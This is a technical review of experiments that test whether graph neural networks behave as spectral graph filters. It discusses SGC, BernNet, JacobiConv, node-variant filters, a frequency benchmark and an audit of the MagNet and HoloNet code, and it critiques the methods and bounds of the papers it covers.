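When researchers choose the frequencies of the input or the target, they know what a filter should return, so they can measure how much frequency creation happens in a trained network. Early experiments of this kind supported describing graph neural networks as filters, but the broadest recent one provided evidence against it.

### Removing high frequencies from the features

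In *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, NT and Maehara (2019) rebuilt the node features of three citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) from only the k lowest-frequency eigenvectors of L̃, the Laplacian with self-loops. They trained a classifier on the rebuilt features and repeated this with larger k. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest 20% of the spectrum, and on Cora adding the remaining frequencies only reduced it.

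NT and Maehara concluded that graph neural networks "only perform low-pass filtering on feature vectors". But their classifier was a two-layer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that processes each node separately. The experiment shows which frequencies of the data help to predict the labels, and a trained graph neural network may use the data differently. They also removed frequencies only in order, starting with the highest. High frequencies that add nothing to the low ones might still predict the labels on their own.

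They also compared real networks. Their model gfNN, which aggregates the raw features twice and passes the result to a perceptron, classified 80.9% of Cora's test papers correctly, against 80.0% for a GCN. The two were also close on Citeseer and Pubmed. Balcilar, Renton and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks in a Spectral Perspective*, found a similar result with a network built around one fixed low-pass filter, (1 − λ/λ_max)⁵, where λ_max is the graph's highest frequency. That network reached 82.7% on Cora, against 81.9% for a GCN. A low-pass filter is evidently enough for these graphs, though neither group put the filter into an already trained GCN, as a substitution test would require.

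In another experiment, NT and Maehara placed 4,000 points on two circles, linked each point to its five nearest neighbours, and trained networks to tell the circles apart from the points' coordinates. gfNN classified 84.6% of the points correctly. SGC, which uses a linear classifier, classified 54.5% correctly, barely better than guessing. Both networks aggregate twice, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from gfNN's nonlinear classifier, which a filter curve does not describe.

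### Frequency profiles

Balcilar and colleagues define a frequency profile for any aggregation operator M, even one that is not a filter. They compute UᵀMU, which is diagonal when M is a filter, and plot its diagonal entries against frequency.

On a ring of 1,001 nodes, GCN's profile is exactly 1 − 2λ/3, which reaches zero at frequency 1.5. On graphs with unequal degrees, the profile is approximately 1 − pλ/(p + 1), where p is the average degree. For CiteSeer, this formula gives a zero at about 1.36, close to the measured zero at about 1.35. UᵀMU also has nonzero off-diagonal entries for both Cora and CiteSeer, so the aggregation step mixes some frequencies, as follows from the algebra for unequal degrees.

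A graph attention network (GAT) has no fixed operator, so they sampled 240 random sets of attention weights on Cora and averaged the profiles. They also trained two-layer attention networks on two collections of protein graphs and computed a profile for each of the 50 attention matrices. The average profile was again close to GCN's, but with more variation around it. From these profiles they predicted that GCN and GAT could produce low-pass effects but not band-pass or high-pass ones.

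The profile covers only the aggregation step, not this mixing, so it concerns the weak form of the filter claim. Balcilar and colleagues tested the strong form's prediction about what trained networks can do by choosing filters and training networks to imitate them.

### Training networks to imitate a known filter

One experiment used a photograph of 100 × 100 pixels as a grid graph, with each pixel joined to its four neighbours. A low-pass, a band-pass and a high-pass filter were each applied to the image. Three-layer networks with about 30,000 parameters each were then trained to turn the original into each filtered version, and their performance was measured by the sum of squared errors.

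| Network | Low-pass | Band-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 15.6 | 79.7 | 29.5 |
| GAT | 10.5 | 79.7 | 29.1 |
| GIN | 11.0 | 63.2 | 14.3 |
| ChebNet | 3.4 | 17.3 | 2.0 |

These are errors on the same image the networks were trained on, so GCN and GAT failed to fit even their training data. When trained on the band-pass target, they again produced a low-pass image. Adding layers made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the aggregation operator can limit a whole trained network, including its nonlinearities.

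Some of the error may be unavoidable, because Balcilar and colleagues defined their target filters by image frequency. A horizontal wave and a diagonal wave can have the same image frequency but different eigenvalues on the grid, so no graph filter matches them exactly.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the features of a node's neighbours to the node's own features, which are multiplied by a learned weight, 1 + ε. Almost every pixel on this grid has four neighbours, so the aggregation step's response at frequency λ is 4(1 − λ) + 1 + ε. After training on the high-pass target, ε was −5.27, −2.21 and −0.47 in the three layers. The first layer's response is therefore −0.27 at frequency 0, −4.27 at frequency 1 and −8.27 at frequency 2, so it has learned to remove nearly all of the lowest frequency.

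This method describes the whole network badly. Multiplying the three responses gives gains with magnitudes of about 3.4, 2.7 and 150 at the same frequencies. The target filter treats frequencies 1 and 2 roughly alike and blocks frequency 0, so the product curve is wrong in two places. The learned weights and nonlinearities between the aggregation steps must have changed the result considerably, since GIN's error on this task was half of GCN's.

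The filter description had its best result with ChebNet. Balcilar and colleagues varied the number of layers and the number of Chebyshev terms per layer on the band-pass task, keeping the number of parameters roughly the same. If the nonlinearities mattered little, a stack of layers would act as a single polynomial whose degree is the sum of the layers' degrees. Their errors show a clear pattern when ordered by this total degree.

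| Total degree | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | | |
| 4 | 47.1 | 46.0 | | 44.9 |
| 6 | 39.6 | | 36.6 | |
| 8 | | 26.8 | | 24.9 |
| 12 | | 18.9 | 17.3 | |
| 18 | | 13.3 | 9.8 | |

The error falls steadily as the total degree rises, and it hardly depends on how the degree is divided among layers, except in the last row. Total degree is also the number of hops that information can travel through the network, so the pattern alone might only reflect reach. But a ChebNet with three layers of degree 1 had an error of 50.1, against 79.7 for a GCN with the same depth and reach. ChebNet's main advantage is that it can learn its filter coefficients.

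### Does a good fit mean the right curve?

To test BernNet, He and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. They used 50 images, five filters defined by graph frequency, and networks with two graph layers and about 2,000 parameters. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the filtered image that each network reproduced.

| Network | Low-pass | High-pass | Band-pass | Band-rejection | Comb |
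|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.987 | 0.236 | 0.115 | 0.944 | 0.298 |
| GAT | 0.991 | 0.753 | 0.482 | 0.965 | 0.696 |
| GPR-GNN | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.855 | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| ChebNet | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.945 |
| BernNet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.987 |

The band-rejection filter removes the middle frequencies, and the comb filter, |sin(πλ)|, has two peaks. He et al. say that GCN and GAT can only handle low-pass filters. This is a fair summary of GCN, but GAT reproduced about three quarters of the variation in the high-pass images, far more than a network that can only smooth could reproduce.

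GCN's 0.944 on band-rejection is only slightly above the score of about 0.92 that a network would get by copying its input, as estimated from the published errors and R² values. Copying would be wrong only by the part that the filter removes, which is the band-pass image. That part is small because most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, which the band-rejection filter leaves almost unchanged. A network can therefore score high on natural images while almost completely failing to learn the filter.

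The same problem affects BernNet's result on the comb filter, though less severely. Its output had an R² of 0.987, but the learned curve that He and colleagues plotted for one image was a smoothed version of the comb filter that missed the exact peaks and did not fall to zero in the valleys. Errors in the curve have little effect on the output's R² at frequencies where the image has little energy, so the score overstates the curve's accuracy.

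BernNet's coefficients also need careful interpretation. He and colleagues say that each one can be interpreted as the filter's value at a particular frequency. But if we set the 11 coefficients of a degree-10 filter to the true values of their band-pass filter, exp(−10(λ − 1)²), the resulting polynomial has a gain of 0.57 at frequency 1, where the true gain is 1, and 0.32 at frequency 0.6, where the true gain is 0.20. Each coefficient controls a wide bump that overlaps its neighbours, so the polynomial is flatter than the coefficients. To fit a narrow filter well, training has to find coefficients that differ from the filter's values. Plotting the polynomial is therefore a better way to see what the filter does than reading its coefficients.

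Newer experiments evaluate the learned frequency response directly. *Data-Driven Graph Filters via Adaptive Spectral Shaping* (2026) plants responses with several peaks and passes random Gaussian signals through them. If the values at different nodes are independent with equal variance, these signals have the same expected energy in every eigenvector, whereas photographs are biased towards low frequencies. The evaluation measures the error in the output and, separately, the difference between the learned and true responses at the graph's eigenvalues.

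Even this leaves the values between the eigenvalues untested. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) fits filters only at the distinct eigenvalues of a ring, freezes them, and then measures their error at other frequencies. For one smooth target on a ring of 40 nodes, the typical error over a dense grid of frequencies was about 0.02 for a polynomial filter and about 0.0005 for a rational filter, whose response is a ratio of polynomials. This is a direct version of the transfer test, possible because the experimenter knows the target at every frequency. But the experiment fits filters alone, without the nonlinear network that usually surrounds them.

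All these tasks are also much easier than ordinary training in one respect, because they provide the filter's correct output at nearly every node, whereas training on Cora provides class labels for only a small share of the nodes. BernNet's success shows that its filter can learn a known curve when the data determine it, but not that the curves it learns from labels on real graphs are right.

### Classifying graphs by frequency

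Balcilar and colleagues also planted frequencies in a classification task. They generated 5,000 images of wave patterns with frequencies between 1 and 5. Images with frequencies between 2 and 2.5 or between 4 and 4.5 were in the negative class, and the rest were in the positive class. They rotated and shifted each pattern, added noise, divided the image into 200 irregular regions, and made each region a node whose only feature was its average brightness. A network had to classify the whole graph.

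With balanced classes, a perceptron that ignored the edges got 50% right, GCN 77.9%, GAT 85.3%, GIN 87.6% and ChebNet 98.2%. Balcilar and colleagues attribute the ranking to the range of filters each network can produce. The ranking fits their prediction, but GCN's score still needs an explanation, because GCN is a low-pass network and did much better than guessing.

One likely explanation is that the task doesn't require a band-pass filter. Every graph starts with the same overall signal strength, and a low-pass filter weakens faster waves more, so the strength of the filtered signal reveals the wave's frequency. ReLU can turn that strength into a positive average, which the network can compare with thresholds. A graph filter alone could not do this, because a wave's average stays near zero however strong the wave is. If GCN solved part of the task this way, its low-pass curve is correct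 but explains the result only together with the nonlinearity. Gama and colleagues proposed the same combination of filter and nonlinearity in their theory of stability.

Results on handwritten digits suggest that frequency profiles alone don't explain accuracy. Each digit was a graph of about 75 image regions, and the networks received only the brightness of each region. ChebNet classified 91.1% of the digits correctly, GAT 62.6% and GCN 11.4%, where guessing would give about 10%. GAT's average frequency profile has a similar shape to GCN's, so it doesn't explain why GAT was 51 percentage points more accurate.

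### Producing a missing band

Dong, Soga and colleagues challenged the filter description more directly in *Graph Neural Networks Are More Than Filters*. On five graphs, they gave a three-layer GCN an input containing one band of frequencies and trained it to output a target from a different band. A filter cannot produce frequencies missing from its input, but the GCN's outputs contained the target band.

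This is enough to show that a trained GCN, taken as a whole, need not be a graph filter. The experiment also adds to the proof about ReLU by showing that ordinary training can find weights that use the new frequencies. Dong and colleagues conclude more broadly that their evidence challenges the view that neighbourhood aggregation dominates what these networks do to frequencies, but the experiment gives less support to that conclusion.

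The main difficulty is that a network does not need a graph to produce a missing band. On the three-node path, let the input be the eigenvector at frequency 1, (0.71, 0, −0.71), and apply the following function to each node separately:

f(x) = 1.71 (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) − 0.71

The output is (0.5, −0.71, 0.5), which is the eigenvector at frequency 2. A perceptron with two hidden units can compute this function without using any edges. In general, if every node has a different input value, a large enough perceptron can give every node any output value, and so produce any frequencies. Dong and colleagues did not run a perceptron or a linear network for comparison, so their experiment cannot show how much of the result depended on the graph.

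The plotted outputs very probably include nodes on which the network was trained, because a graph Fourier transform needs a value at every node. The appendix does not specify which nodes were plotted, and it gives the data split as "80/20/20", which adds up to more than 100%. If 80% of the nodes were in the training set, a network that had memorized their targets would show most of the missing band.

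Generalizing to unseen nodes would be difficult in this task. Signals from two separate frequency bands are orthogonal, so the input and target values have no linear relation through the origin over the whole graph. A network could predict the target at an unseen node only from a nonlinear relation or from the node's surroundings, and these may not predict it either. Reporting the error on unseen nodes would show whether the network learned a rule or memorized the target values.

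The result also seems to conflict with Balcilar and colleagues' photograph experiment, where a GCN could not output the middle frequencies even though its input contained them. The two findings are compatible if success depends on how easily a network can memorize the target. The photograph had 10,000 pixels with one feature each, and many neighbouring pixels look alike, so it would be hard for a small GCN to give each pixel its own value.

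NT and Maehara prove a limit on frequency creation that bears on this. ReLU never increases the difference between two neighbouring values, so it cannot increase the sum of squared differences over the edges. They deduce that if a signal has no frequency above ε, then after ReLU the energy above frequency √ε is at most √ε times the input's energy. For a very smooth signal with frequencies up to 0.01, at most 10% can end up above frequency 0.1. (These are frequencies of the Laplacian with self-loops, and nodes with more neighbours count for more of the energy.)

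Their argument extends to a whole network that averages over neighbours. Averaging cannot increase the sum of squared differences either, and adding a constant to every node leaves it unchanged, so only the weight matrices can increase it. Suppose the input has no frequency above 0.01 and the output has the same energy, but only at frequencies above 1. Then the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector must multiply to at least 10, which three layers with a factor of 2.2 each would satisfy. Results like those Dong and colleagues report are therefore possible under this limit, but turning very smooth signals into rough ones requires the weights to amplify the signal, which common weight penalties discourage.

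The experiment by Dong and colleagues shows that a GCN can be trained to output frequencies its input lacks. However, it rewards the network for creating frequencies, whereas a classifier for research papers is rewarded for this only if new frequencies help it separate the classes. Running the response test on a GCN trained on ordinary labels would show whether it also creates frequencies to any important degree.

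### Fourteen networks across the spectrum

The benchmark in the same paper measures how well networks use information from each part of the spectrum. Dong and colleagues divided the frequencies into bins and built a classification task for each bin. They trained 14 kinds of two-layer network on six graphs, with three runs per bin. The networks were most accurate at low and high frequencies and least accurate in the middle.

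GCN's filter predicts this V-shaped curve of accuracy against frequency, because the size of its gain falls to zero a little above frequency 1 and then rises again. Near that point, the aggregation step erases the signal, and no later weights can restore it. The dip is therefore at least consistent with the filter account, though the V would refute the "low-pass" label if that meant that accuracy falls steadily with frequency. Comparing the position of each network's minimum accuracy with the zero of its own filter would be a sharper test.

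Some of the average ranks are also what a filter account would predict, with 1 the best possible rank and 14 the worst.

| Network | Average rank | Treatment of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 3.17 | Separate weights for a node and its neighbours |
| GCN | 7.67 | Fixed aggregation operator |
| FAGCN | 12.00 | Designed for flexible filtering |
| APPNP | 13.67 | Fixed low-pass polynomial |

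APPNP, the most strongly low-pass of these four by design, came last or close to last. Its filter coefficients come from personalized PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. With a typical setting, α = 0.1, and many aggregation steps, its gains are about 1, 0.10 and 0.05 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. GraphSAGE did well, and its design is more flexible than the word "aggregation" suggests. If one weight matrix acts on a node's own features and another on the average of its neighbours' features, each pair of channels has a response of the form a + b(1 − λ). Training can choose a and b to make this response low-pass or high-pass. A matrix-valued filter can describe this behaviour without assuming that the network creates new frequencies.

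FAGCN is the main problem for the filter account. It was designed to adapt to different frequencies, yet 11 of the 14 networks outperformed it on average. Evidently, a network's ability to represent a filter does not guarantee that training will find it. This is evidence against choosing or explaining a network by the filters it could produce. It is weaker evidence about the filters that the trained networks used, because the benchmark measures accuracy and does not compare any trained network with its curve.

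The detailed results also need checking, because the ranking of networks within each frequency band differs between the paper's tables and its main text. In the tables, GCN ties for last place in the middle band. Small differences in rank may not mean much, since there were only three runs per bin.

Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with deeper networks and found that the curves kept their shape from two to four layers. This is modest evidence against the idea that repeated aggregation controls accuracy, at least up to four layers. A pure filter account might predict a change, because a gain of 0.5 falls to 0.25 after two layers and about 0.06 after four, which should make frequencies on either side of the dip much weaker. However, later weights can amplify a weak signal again if there is little noise, unless the gain is exactly zero.

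### Turning signals into classes

The benchmark's targets start as continuous signals, and Dong and colleagues turn them into classes by cutting the range from −1 to 1 into k equal intervals. This changes the target's frequencies, because rounding is a nonlinear operation on each node. If it changed them a lot, a task labelled "middle frequencies" might really contain others. To rule this out, the paper gives an upper bound on the change for a graph with n nodes:

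2(4n/k²)^(1/n)

The bound is on the distance between two energy distributions, which list the share of each signal's energy at every frequency. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the distance cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41). It reaches √2 when each signal has all its energy at a single frequency and the two frequencies differ.

For 7,650 nodes, the size of the Photo graph, and ten classes, the formula gives 2.002. This allows a larger change than is possible, so the formula guarantees nothing. Adding classes barely lowers the value, because raising almost any number to the power 1/n brings it close to 1. On this graph, the value would fall below √2 only with more than 10^577 classes.

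The exponent comes from a mistake in the proof. Rounding changes each node's value by at most the width of an interval, 2/k, so the length of the change to the whole signal is at most the diagonal of an n-dimensional cube with sides of 2/k. That diagonal is the square root of 4n/k², but the proof takes the n-th root. Correcting this changes the bound to 4√n/k. For Photo, the corrected bound is about 35 with ten classes and is informative only with at least 248 classes.

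The classes can still be good when the bound fails. With ten classes, replacing each value by the middle of its interval typically causes an error of about 0.06. If the target's values are typically about 0.3 in size, the error has 4% of the signal's energy, regardless of the number of nodes. Researchers could check this for each task by comparing the graph Fourier transforms of the rounded and original targets.

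Equal intervals create another problem when a target is concentrated on a few nodes, as many eigenvectors are. If one node has the value 1 and nearly all the others are close to 0, an odd number of classes puts almost every node in the middle class. A network could then be highly accurate by always predicting that class. Concentration can differ between frequency bands, so class sizes could explain part of a V-shaped accuracy curve. Plotting each network's accuracy next to the share of nodes in the largest class would separate this effect from the network's ability to use a frequency.

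## Experiments that remove or replace parts of a network

If a trained network is in effect a graph filter, it should do almost as well without its nonlinearities. Several groups have built networks that omit or replace the nonlinearities, but they trained these networks from scratch instead of altering trained ones. Good accuracy therefore shows only that a filter is enough for the task.

### Removing ReLU from a GCN

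Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed every ReLU between the layers of a GCN. The weight matrices then collapse into a single matrix Θ, and a network with K layers becomes

softmax(S^K X Θ)

where S is GCN's aggregation operator and softmax turns each node's scores into class probabilities. They called this network SGC, for simple graph convolution. A filter curve describes SGC exactly up to the softmax. Every channel passes through a filter with gain (1 − λ̃)^K, and a linear classifier does the rest. On Cora, self-loops lower the highest frequency from 2 to about 1.5, so a filter with K = 2 keeps the lowest frequency at full strength, removes frequency 1 and keeps a quarter of the highest.

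These are the percentages of test papers that SGC and three nonlinear networks classified correctly.

| Network | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | 81.0 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
| GCN | 81.4 | 70.9 | 79.0 |
| GAT | 83.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| GIN | 77.6 | 66.1 | 77.0 |

SGC stayed within one point of GCN on all three graphs. It also matched or slightly beat GCN on four of five text-classification datasets and trailed by 0.4 points on the fifth. GCN ran out of memory on a graph of 233,000 Reddit posts, where SGC scored 94.9, compared with 95.0 for GraphSAGE and 96.4 for the best network. Wu and colleagues concluded that GCN's power probably comes from repeated aggregation rather than from its nonlinearities.

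Cora is a weak test of that conclusion because it has 1,433 features per paper and only 140 labelled papers. With so many features, a linear classifier can fit any labels for those papers if their filtered features are linearly independent, so ReLU can add little. In contrast, SGC barely beat guessing on the two-circle task from NT and Maehara, where each node has only two features and the boundary is not a straight line.

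Wu and colleagues also reported tasks where SGC did poorly or needed an extra component. In classifying whole graphs, it performed about as well as a comparable GCN but much worse than GIN. On QM8, where the task is to predict quantum-chemical properties of molecules, its average error was 0.03, against 0.01 for two more complex networks. To recognise images of unfamiliar categories from the categories' names, SGC needed a perceptron in front of it to convert word vectors into image features. This result is consistent with describing the aggregation as a filter, but the filter curve would leave out the perceptron, which the network needs.

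*Graph-adaptive Rectified Linear Unit for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that removing the nonlinearities sacrifices the efficiency of depth. In SGC, an extra layer only raises K by one and adds no new intermediate features for later layers to build on. This is a reasonable explanation for SGC's trouble with molecules, but it rests on argument rather than measurement.

### A linear network that learns its filters

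SGC's filter is fixed, so when SGC does badly, the cause may be that particular filter rather than the lack of nonlinearity. JacobiConv, which Wang and Zhang built alongside their theorem on linear networks, avoids this problem. It passes the node features through one linear layer and then applies a separate learned polynomial filter for each output class, with no nonlinearity anywhere. It is named after the Jacobi polynomials, a family that has two adjustable parameters and includes the Chebyshev polynomials.

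Wang and Zhang trained on 60% of each graph's nodes, a far larger share than in the usual Cora test. The accuracies on seven of their ten graphs were as follows.

| Graph | GCN | GPR-GNN | BernNet | JacobiConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Pubmed | 86.7 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Photo | 88.3 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Chameleon | 59.6 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| Squirrel | 46.8 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
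| Actor | 33.2 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 41.2 |
| Texas | 77.4 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 93.4 |

JacobiConv came first on every graph except Actor, though on Texas and Cora its lead over BernNet was within the margin of error. These results are much better evidence than SGC's that filters can be enough for classifying nodes, because they include heterophilic graphs where GCN does poorly. A version with one filter shared by all classes, which a single curve and a weight matrix describe completely, was still competitive. It lost only 0.8 points on average, and nothing on Cora.

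The experiments provide less evidence about whether nonlinearity is useful. Wang and Zhang replaced JacobiConv's linear layer with a two-layer ReLU perceptron, and average accuracy fell by 4.4 points. They suggest that the extra parameters may have caused overfitting, but the perceptron's hidden layer has only as many units as there are classes. On Cora, this adds about 50 weights to roughly 10,000, which is hardly enough to cause overfitting. A more likely cause is the placement of the ReLU, which erased negative values in a layer of seven units, where few other channels could preserve the information. On Photo, accuracy dropped from 95.4% to 85.7% and varied widely between runs, and adding a residual connection around the perceptron brought it back to 94.2%.

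It also put the ReLU before the filter, whereas a GCN has one between aggregation steps. JacobiConv's lead over GCN doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinearities either, because the two networks also use different filters.

Wang and Zhang trained linear networks that differed only in which of four polynomial families was used to write the filter. With the same degree, all four families can represent exactly the same filters, yet accuracy on Squirrel was 37.9% with plain powers, 44.5% with Bernstein polynomials, 55.8% with Jacobi polynomials and 56.7% with Chebyshev polynomials. So if a linear replacement does badly, there may still be a suitable filter that training failed to find.

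### Replacing ReLU with a linear operation that creates frequencies

Removing ReLU takes away two things at once, the network's nonlinearity and its ability to create frequencies. Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi (2021), in *Node-Variant Graph Filters in Graph Neural Networks*, tried to separate them. They replaced ReLU with a linear operation that resembles a polynomial filter but has different coefficients at each node:

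y_i = h_i0 x_i + h_i1 (Sx)_i + … + h_iK (S^K x)_i

S can be any matrix whose off-diagonal entries are nonzero only where the graph has an edge, such as the adjacency matrix or a Laplacian. The filter is an ordinary polynomial filter if every node uses the same coefficients, but it generally creates frequencies absent from the input if the coefficients differ between nodes.

The three-node path gives a simple example with K = 0. Let the coefficients be 1 at the left and middle nodes and 0 at the right node. The node-wise filter then turns the eigenvector at frequency 1, (0.71, 0, −0.71), into (0.71, 0, 0), which has components at all three frequencies. ReLU gives the same output for this input. If the input's sign is flipped, the filter returns (−0.71, 0, 0) because it is linear, while ReLU returns (0, 0, 0.71).

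The main task was to decide whether Jane Austen wrote a passage of about 1,000 words. The graph has 189 nodes, one for each function word (a word such as "the" or "of" that carries little meaning of its own), and 9,812 edges that record which of these words tend to occur near each other in Austen's texts. Each passage is a graph signal that gives the frequency of each function word. The training set had 1,464 passages, 118 of which were used for validation. The test set had 78 passages, half by Austen and half by her contemporaries.

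Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi compared four networks with the same number of channels and the same learning rate, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the texts.

| What follows the ordinary filter | Linear | Creates frequencies | Error on Austen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | Considerably higher than with ReLU |
| Node-wise filter designed to imitate ReLU | Yes | Yes | About halfway between |
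| Node-wise filter with learned coefficients | Yes | Yes | Same as with ReLU |
| ReLU | No | Yes | Baseline |

The paper attributes the difference between the first and third networks to frequency creation, because both are linear. The third and fourth both create frequencies, so their equal errors suggest that nonlinearity itself added nothing. The paper concludes that frequency creation is the main reason the ReLU network beats a plain filter. If so, a filter curve for the ReLU network would omit the main source of its advantage.

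Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi repeated the analysis for 21 other authors. For 11, the pattern was the same as for Austen. For 7, the learned node-wise filter did better than ReLU, and for the remaining 3, all the networks did about equally well. They infer that high frequencies matter less for those three authors, but they base this on the same error rates it is supposed to explain. Measuring the frequencies in each author's texts would test it. The film-recommendation task offers better support, since its signals have little high-frequency content and the plain filter did about as well as the other two networks.

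### More frequencies or more coefficients?

The learned node-wise filter also has far more coefficients than an ordinary filter of degree 3 (756 on this graph, compared with 4). Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi proved that a node-wise filter generally creates frequencies as soon as its nodes differ in their responses. The effect of giving nodes separate coefficients therefore cannot be tested without frequency creation, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

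The designed filter partly answers this objection. Its coefficients come from a formula that uses the averages and correlations of the training signals to match ReLU's output as closely as possible. Training adjusts only the ordinary filter and the final layer, as in the plain network. The designed filter still closed about half of the gap, so extra trained coefficients cannot be the only reason the gap narrowed.

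A more basic problem is that the node-wise filter may not expand what the network can represent. All four networks end with a learned linear readout that turns the node values into a decision. If the readout has a separate weight for every word in every channel, as a fully connected layer does, each of the three linear networks computes a weighted sum of the 189 word frequencies, plus a constant. The plain network can already produce every such sum, because its filter can leave the signal unchanged and the readout can supply the weights. The node-wise filter's lower error would then have to come from the course of training, which lasted only 25 passes through the data.

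Suppose instead that the readout treats all words alike. The plain network can then distinguish words only by their positions in the graph, whereas a node-wise filter can learn that "upon" is evidence for Austen and "the" isn't. That would help to recognise an author's style, and we can explain why without referring to graph frequencies.

In both cases, the experiment does not show whether creating frequencies causes the improvement or is a by-product of it. A useful control would be to repeat the test on a graph with the same words but randomly rearranged edges. The node-wise filter would still create frequencies, but they would be unrelated to how Austen uses words. If the filter did equally well on this graph, the graph frequencies could hardly explain the improvement.

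The small test set is another reason for some caution. *EdgeNets* (2020) reports an error of 7.4% on a similar Austen task for a network that combines node-wise filters with ReLU, which would be about six mistakes on 78 test passages. Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi found that their learned node-wise network performed 20% better than a graph attention network. At this error rate, that is a difference of about one passage per split.

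In the same comparison, SGC's error was about twice the attention network's, and GCN's was about 30% higher than the attention network's. SGC had a ReLU after its filter here, so its result is not another failure of a linear model. One likely reason is its stronger smoothing, since SGC aggregates at least twice before its ReLU and the passages contain a large high-frequency component. If so, the filter curve correctly predicted a weakness of a trained nonlinear network.

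### What a single high frequency turns into

Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi also fed the highest-frequency eigenvector into their trained networks and plotted the frequencies in the first stage's output. This applied the response test to networks that had learned an ordinary classification task, whereas Dong and colleagues had trained their GCN specifically to produce missing frequencies.

The plain filter returned only the frequency it received. The ReLU network returned components at every frequency, with a marked peak at the low end. The learned node-wise filter also returned components at every frequency, but they were spread much more evenly. So the ReLU network is not a graph filter on this input, and ordinary training did not remove the mixing of frequencies.

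The amount of mixing on real passages is less certain, because word frequencies are never negative and ReLU changes few values if a filter leaves most of them positive. A more direct check would be to run the same trained network on the 78 test passages and measure what share of the energy comes from ReLU's mixing.

The plots also weaken the case for the theory that ReLU helps by moving information to low frequencies. The ReLU network had the low-frequency peak that the theory predicts, but the node-wise filter was just as accurate without one, so the peak can't be necessary for good performance on this task.

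### An audit of two directed networks

The experiments so far change a network on purpose, but a network may also differ from its published description by accident. A filter curve derived from the description then doesn't explain the network that was run. Jiang and colleagues claim that coding errors turned MagNet and HoloNet, two spectral networks for directed graphs, into simple message-passing networks, and that performance "becomes weak" when the code follows the stated method.

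MagNet represents an edge from one node to another by the complex number 0.5e^(iα), and the same edge in the reverse direction by 0.5e^(−iα), where α = 2πq and the designer chooses q. These numbers form a matrix. Jiang and colleagues found that the code builds the Laplacian by subtracting a normalized version of this matrix from I, then subtracts I from the result before computing Chebyshev polynomials. They call the second subtraction an error.

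*MagNet* (2021) explicitly rescales the Laplacian to (2/λ_max)L − I, as ChebNet does. With the usual approximation λ_max ≈ 2, this becomes L − I. Without the rescaling, Chebyshev polynomials grow quickly, and the degree-3 polynomial already equals 26 at frequency 2.

The subtraction also makes no difference to which filters a layer can represent. For degree 1, with learned weight matrices W₁ and W₂,

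XW₁ + (L − I)XW₂ = X(W₁ − W₂) + LXW₂

so every layer that uses L − I has an equivalent that uses L, with different weights. The same is true for higher degrees. "Correcting" the code could still make training harder, but any loss of accuracy would then come from departing from the published method.

The audit's second argument about MagNet doesn't depend on the alleged error. Jiang and colleagues leave out the nonlinearity and reduce a MagNet layer to a sum of three terms: the node's own features, an average over its neighbours, and sin α times the difference between its incoming and outgoing neighbours. The first two are essentially GraphSAGE with a different normalization. Jiang and colleagues argue that the third contributes little and that MagNet works best when sin α is close to zero, but the results in the MagNet paper suggest otherwise.

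| | Cornell | Texas | Wisconsin | Cora-ML | Telegram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChebNet accuracy | 79.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| GraphSAGE accuracy | 80.0 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 82.3 | 56.6 |
| MagNet accuracy | 84.3 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| Best q for MagNet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| sin α at that q | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.81 |

The best sin α was zero on Cora-ML, where MagNet did about as well as ChebNet, but it was large on three of the other four graphs. At q = 0.25, one-way edges affect the layer only through the third term. The first three graphs are small and their results vary by several points between splits, so Telegram is the most informative case.

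Telegram is a network of 245 channels on the messaging service, divided into four classes. Jiang and colleagues tested a perceptron on it, along with Dir-GNN, a message-passing network that has separate weights for incoming and outgoing neighbours. The perceptron reached 89.4% using only each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing links. Dir-GNN reached 93.0% with GCN's normalization. When it averaged over neighbours as GraphSAGE does, it reached 74.2%, and only 38.0% if every node had the same constant feature. Averaging hides how many neighbours a node has, because the average of equal numbers is the same however many there are.

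This explains GraphSAGE's poor result well, but it doesn't fully explain MagNet's good one. GCN and ChebNet use the same kind of normalization as MagNet but reached only 73.4% and 70.2%. The perceptron also needed both link counts; either one alone gave about 64%. Direction evidently matters on this graph, and it enters the audit's formula through the third term.

The charge against HoloNet is more serious. Koke and Cremers (2023), in *HoloNets*, extend spectral filters to directed graphs without a graph Fourier transform and give a frequency-response interpretation of the new filters. According to Jiang and colleagues, the module behind the results on Chameleon and Squirrel should have combined information from one hop, two hops and so on. Instead the code computed only one-hop terms with shrinking coefficients:

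AᵀXW₀ + ½AᵀXW₁ + … + 2^(−k)AᵀXW_k

This equals AᵀX multiplied by a single matrix, W₀ + ½W₁ + … + 2^(−k)W_k. If the audit is right, a multi-hop frequency response would misdescribe those trained layers, however accurate the network was. One could confirm this without reading the code by changing the features of a node two hops away, which should alter a multi-hop layer's output but leave a one-hop layer's output exactly the same.

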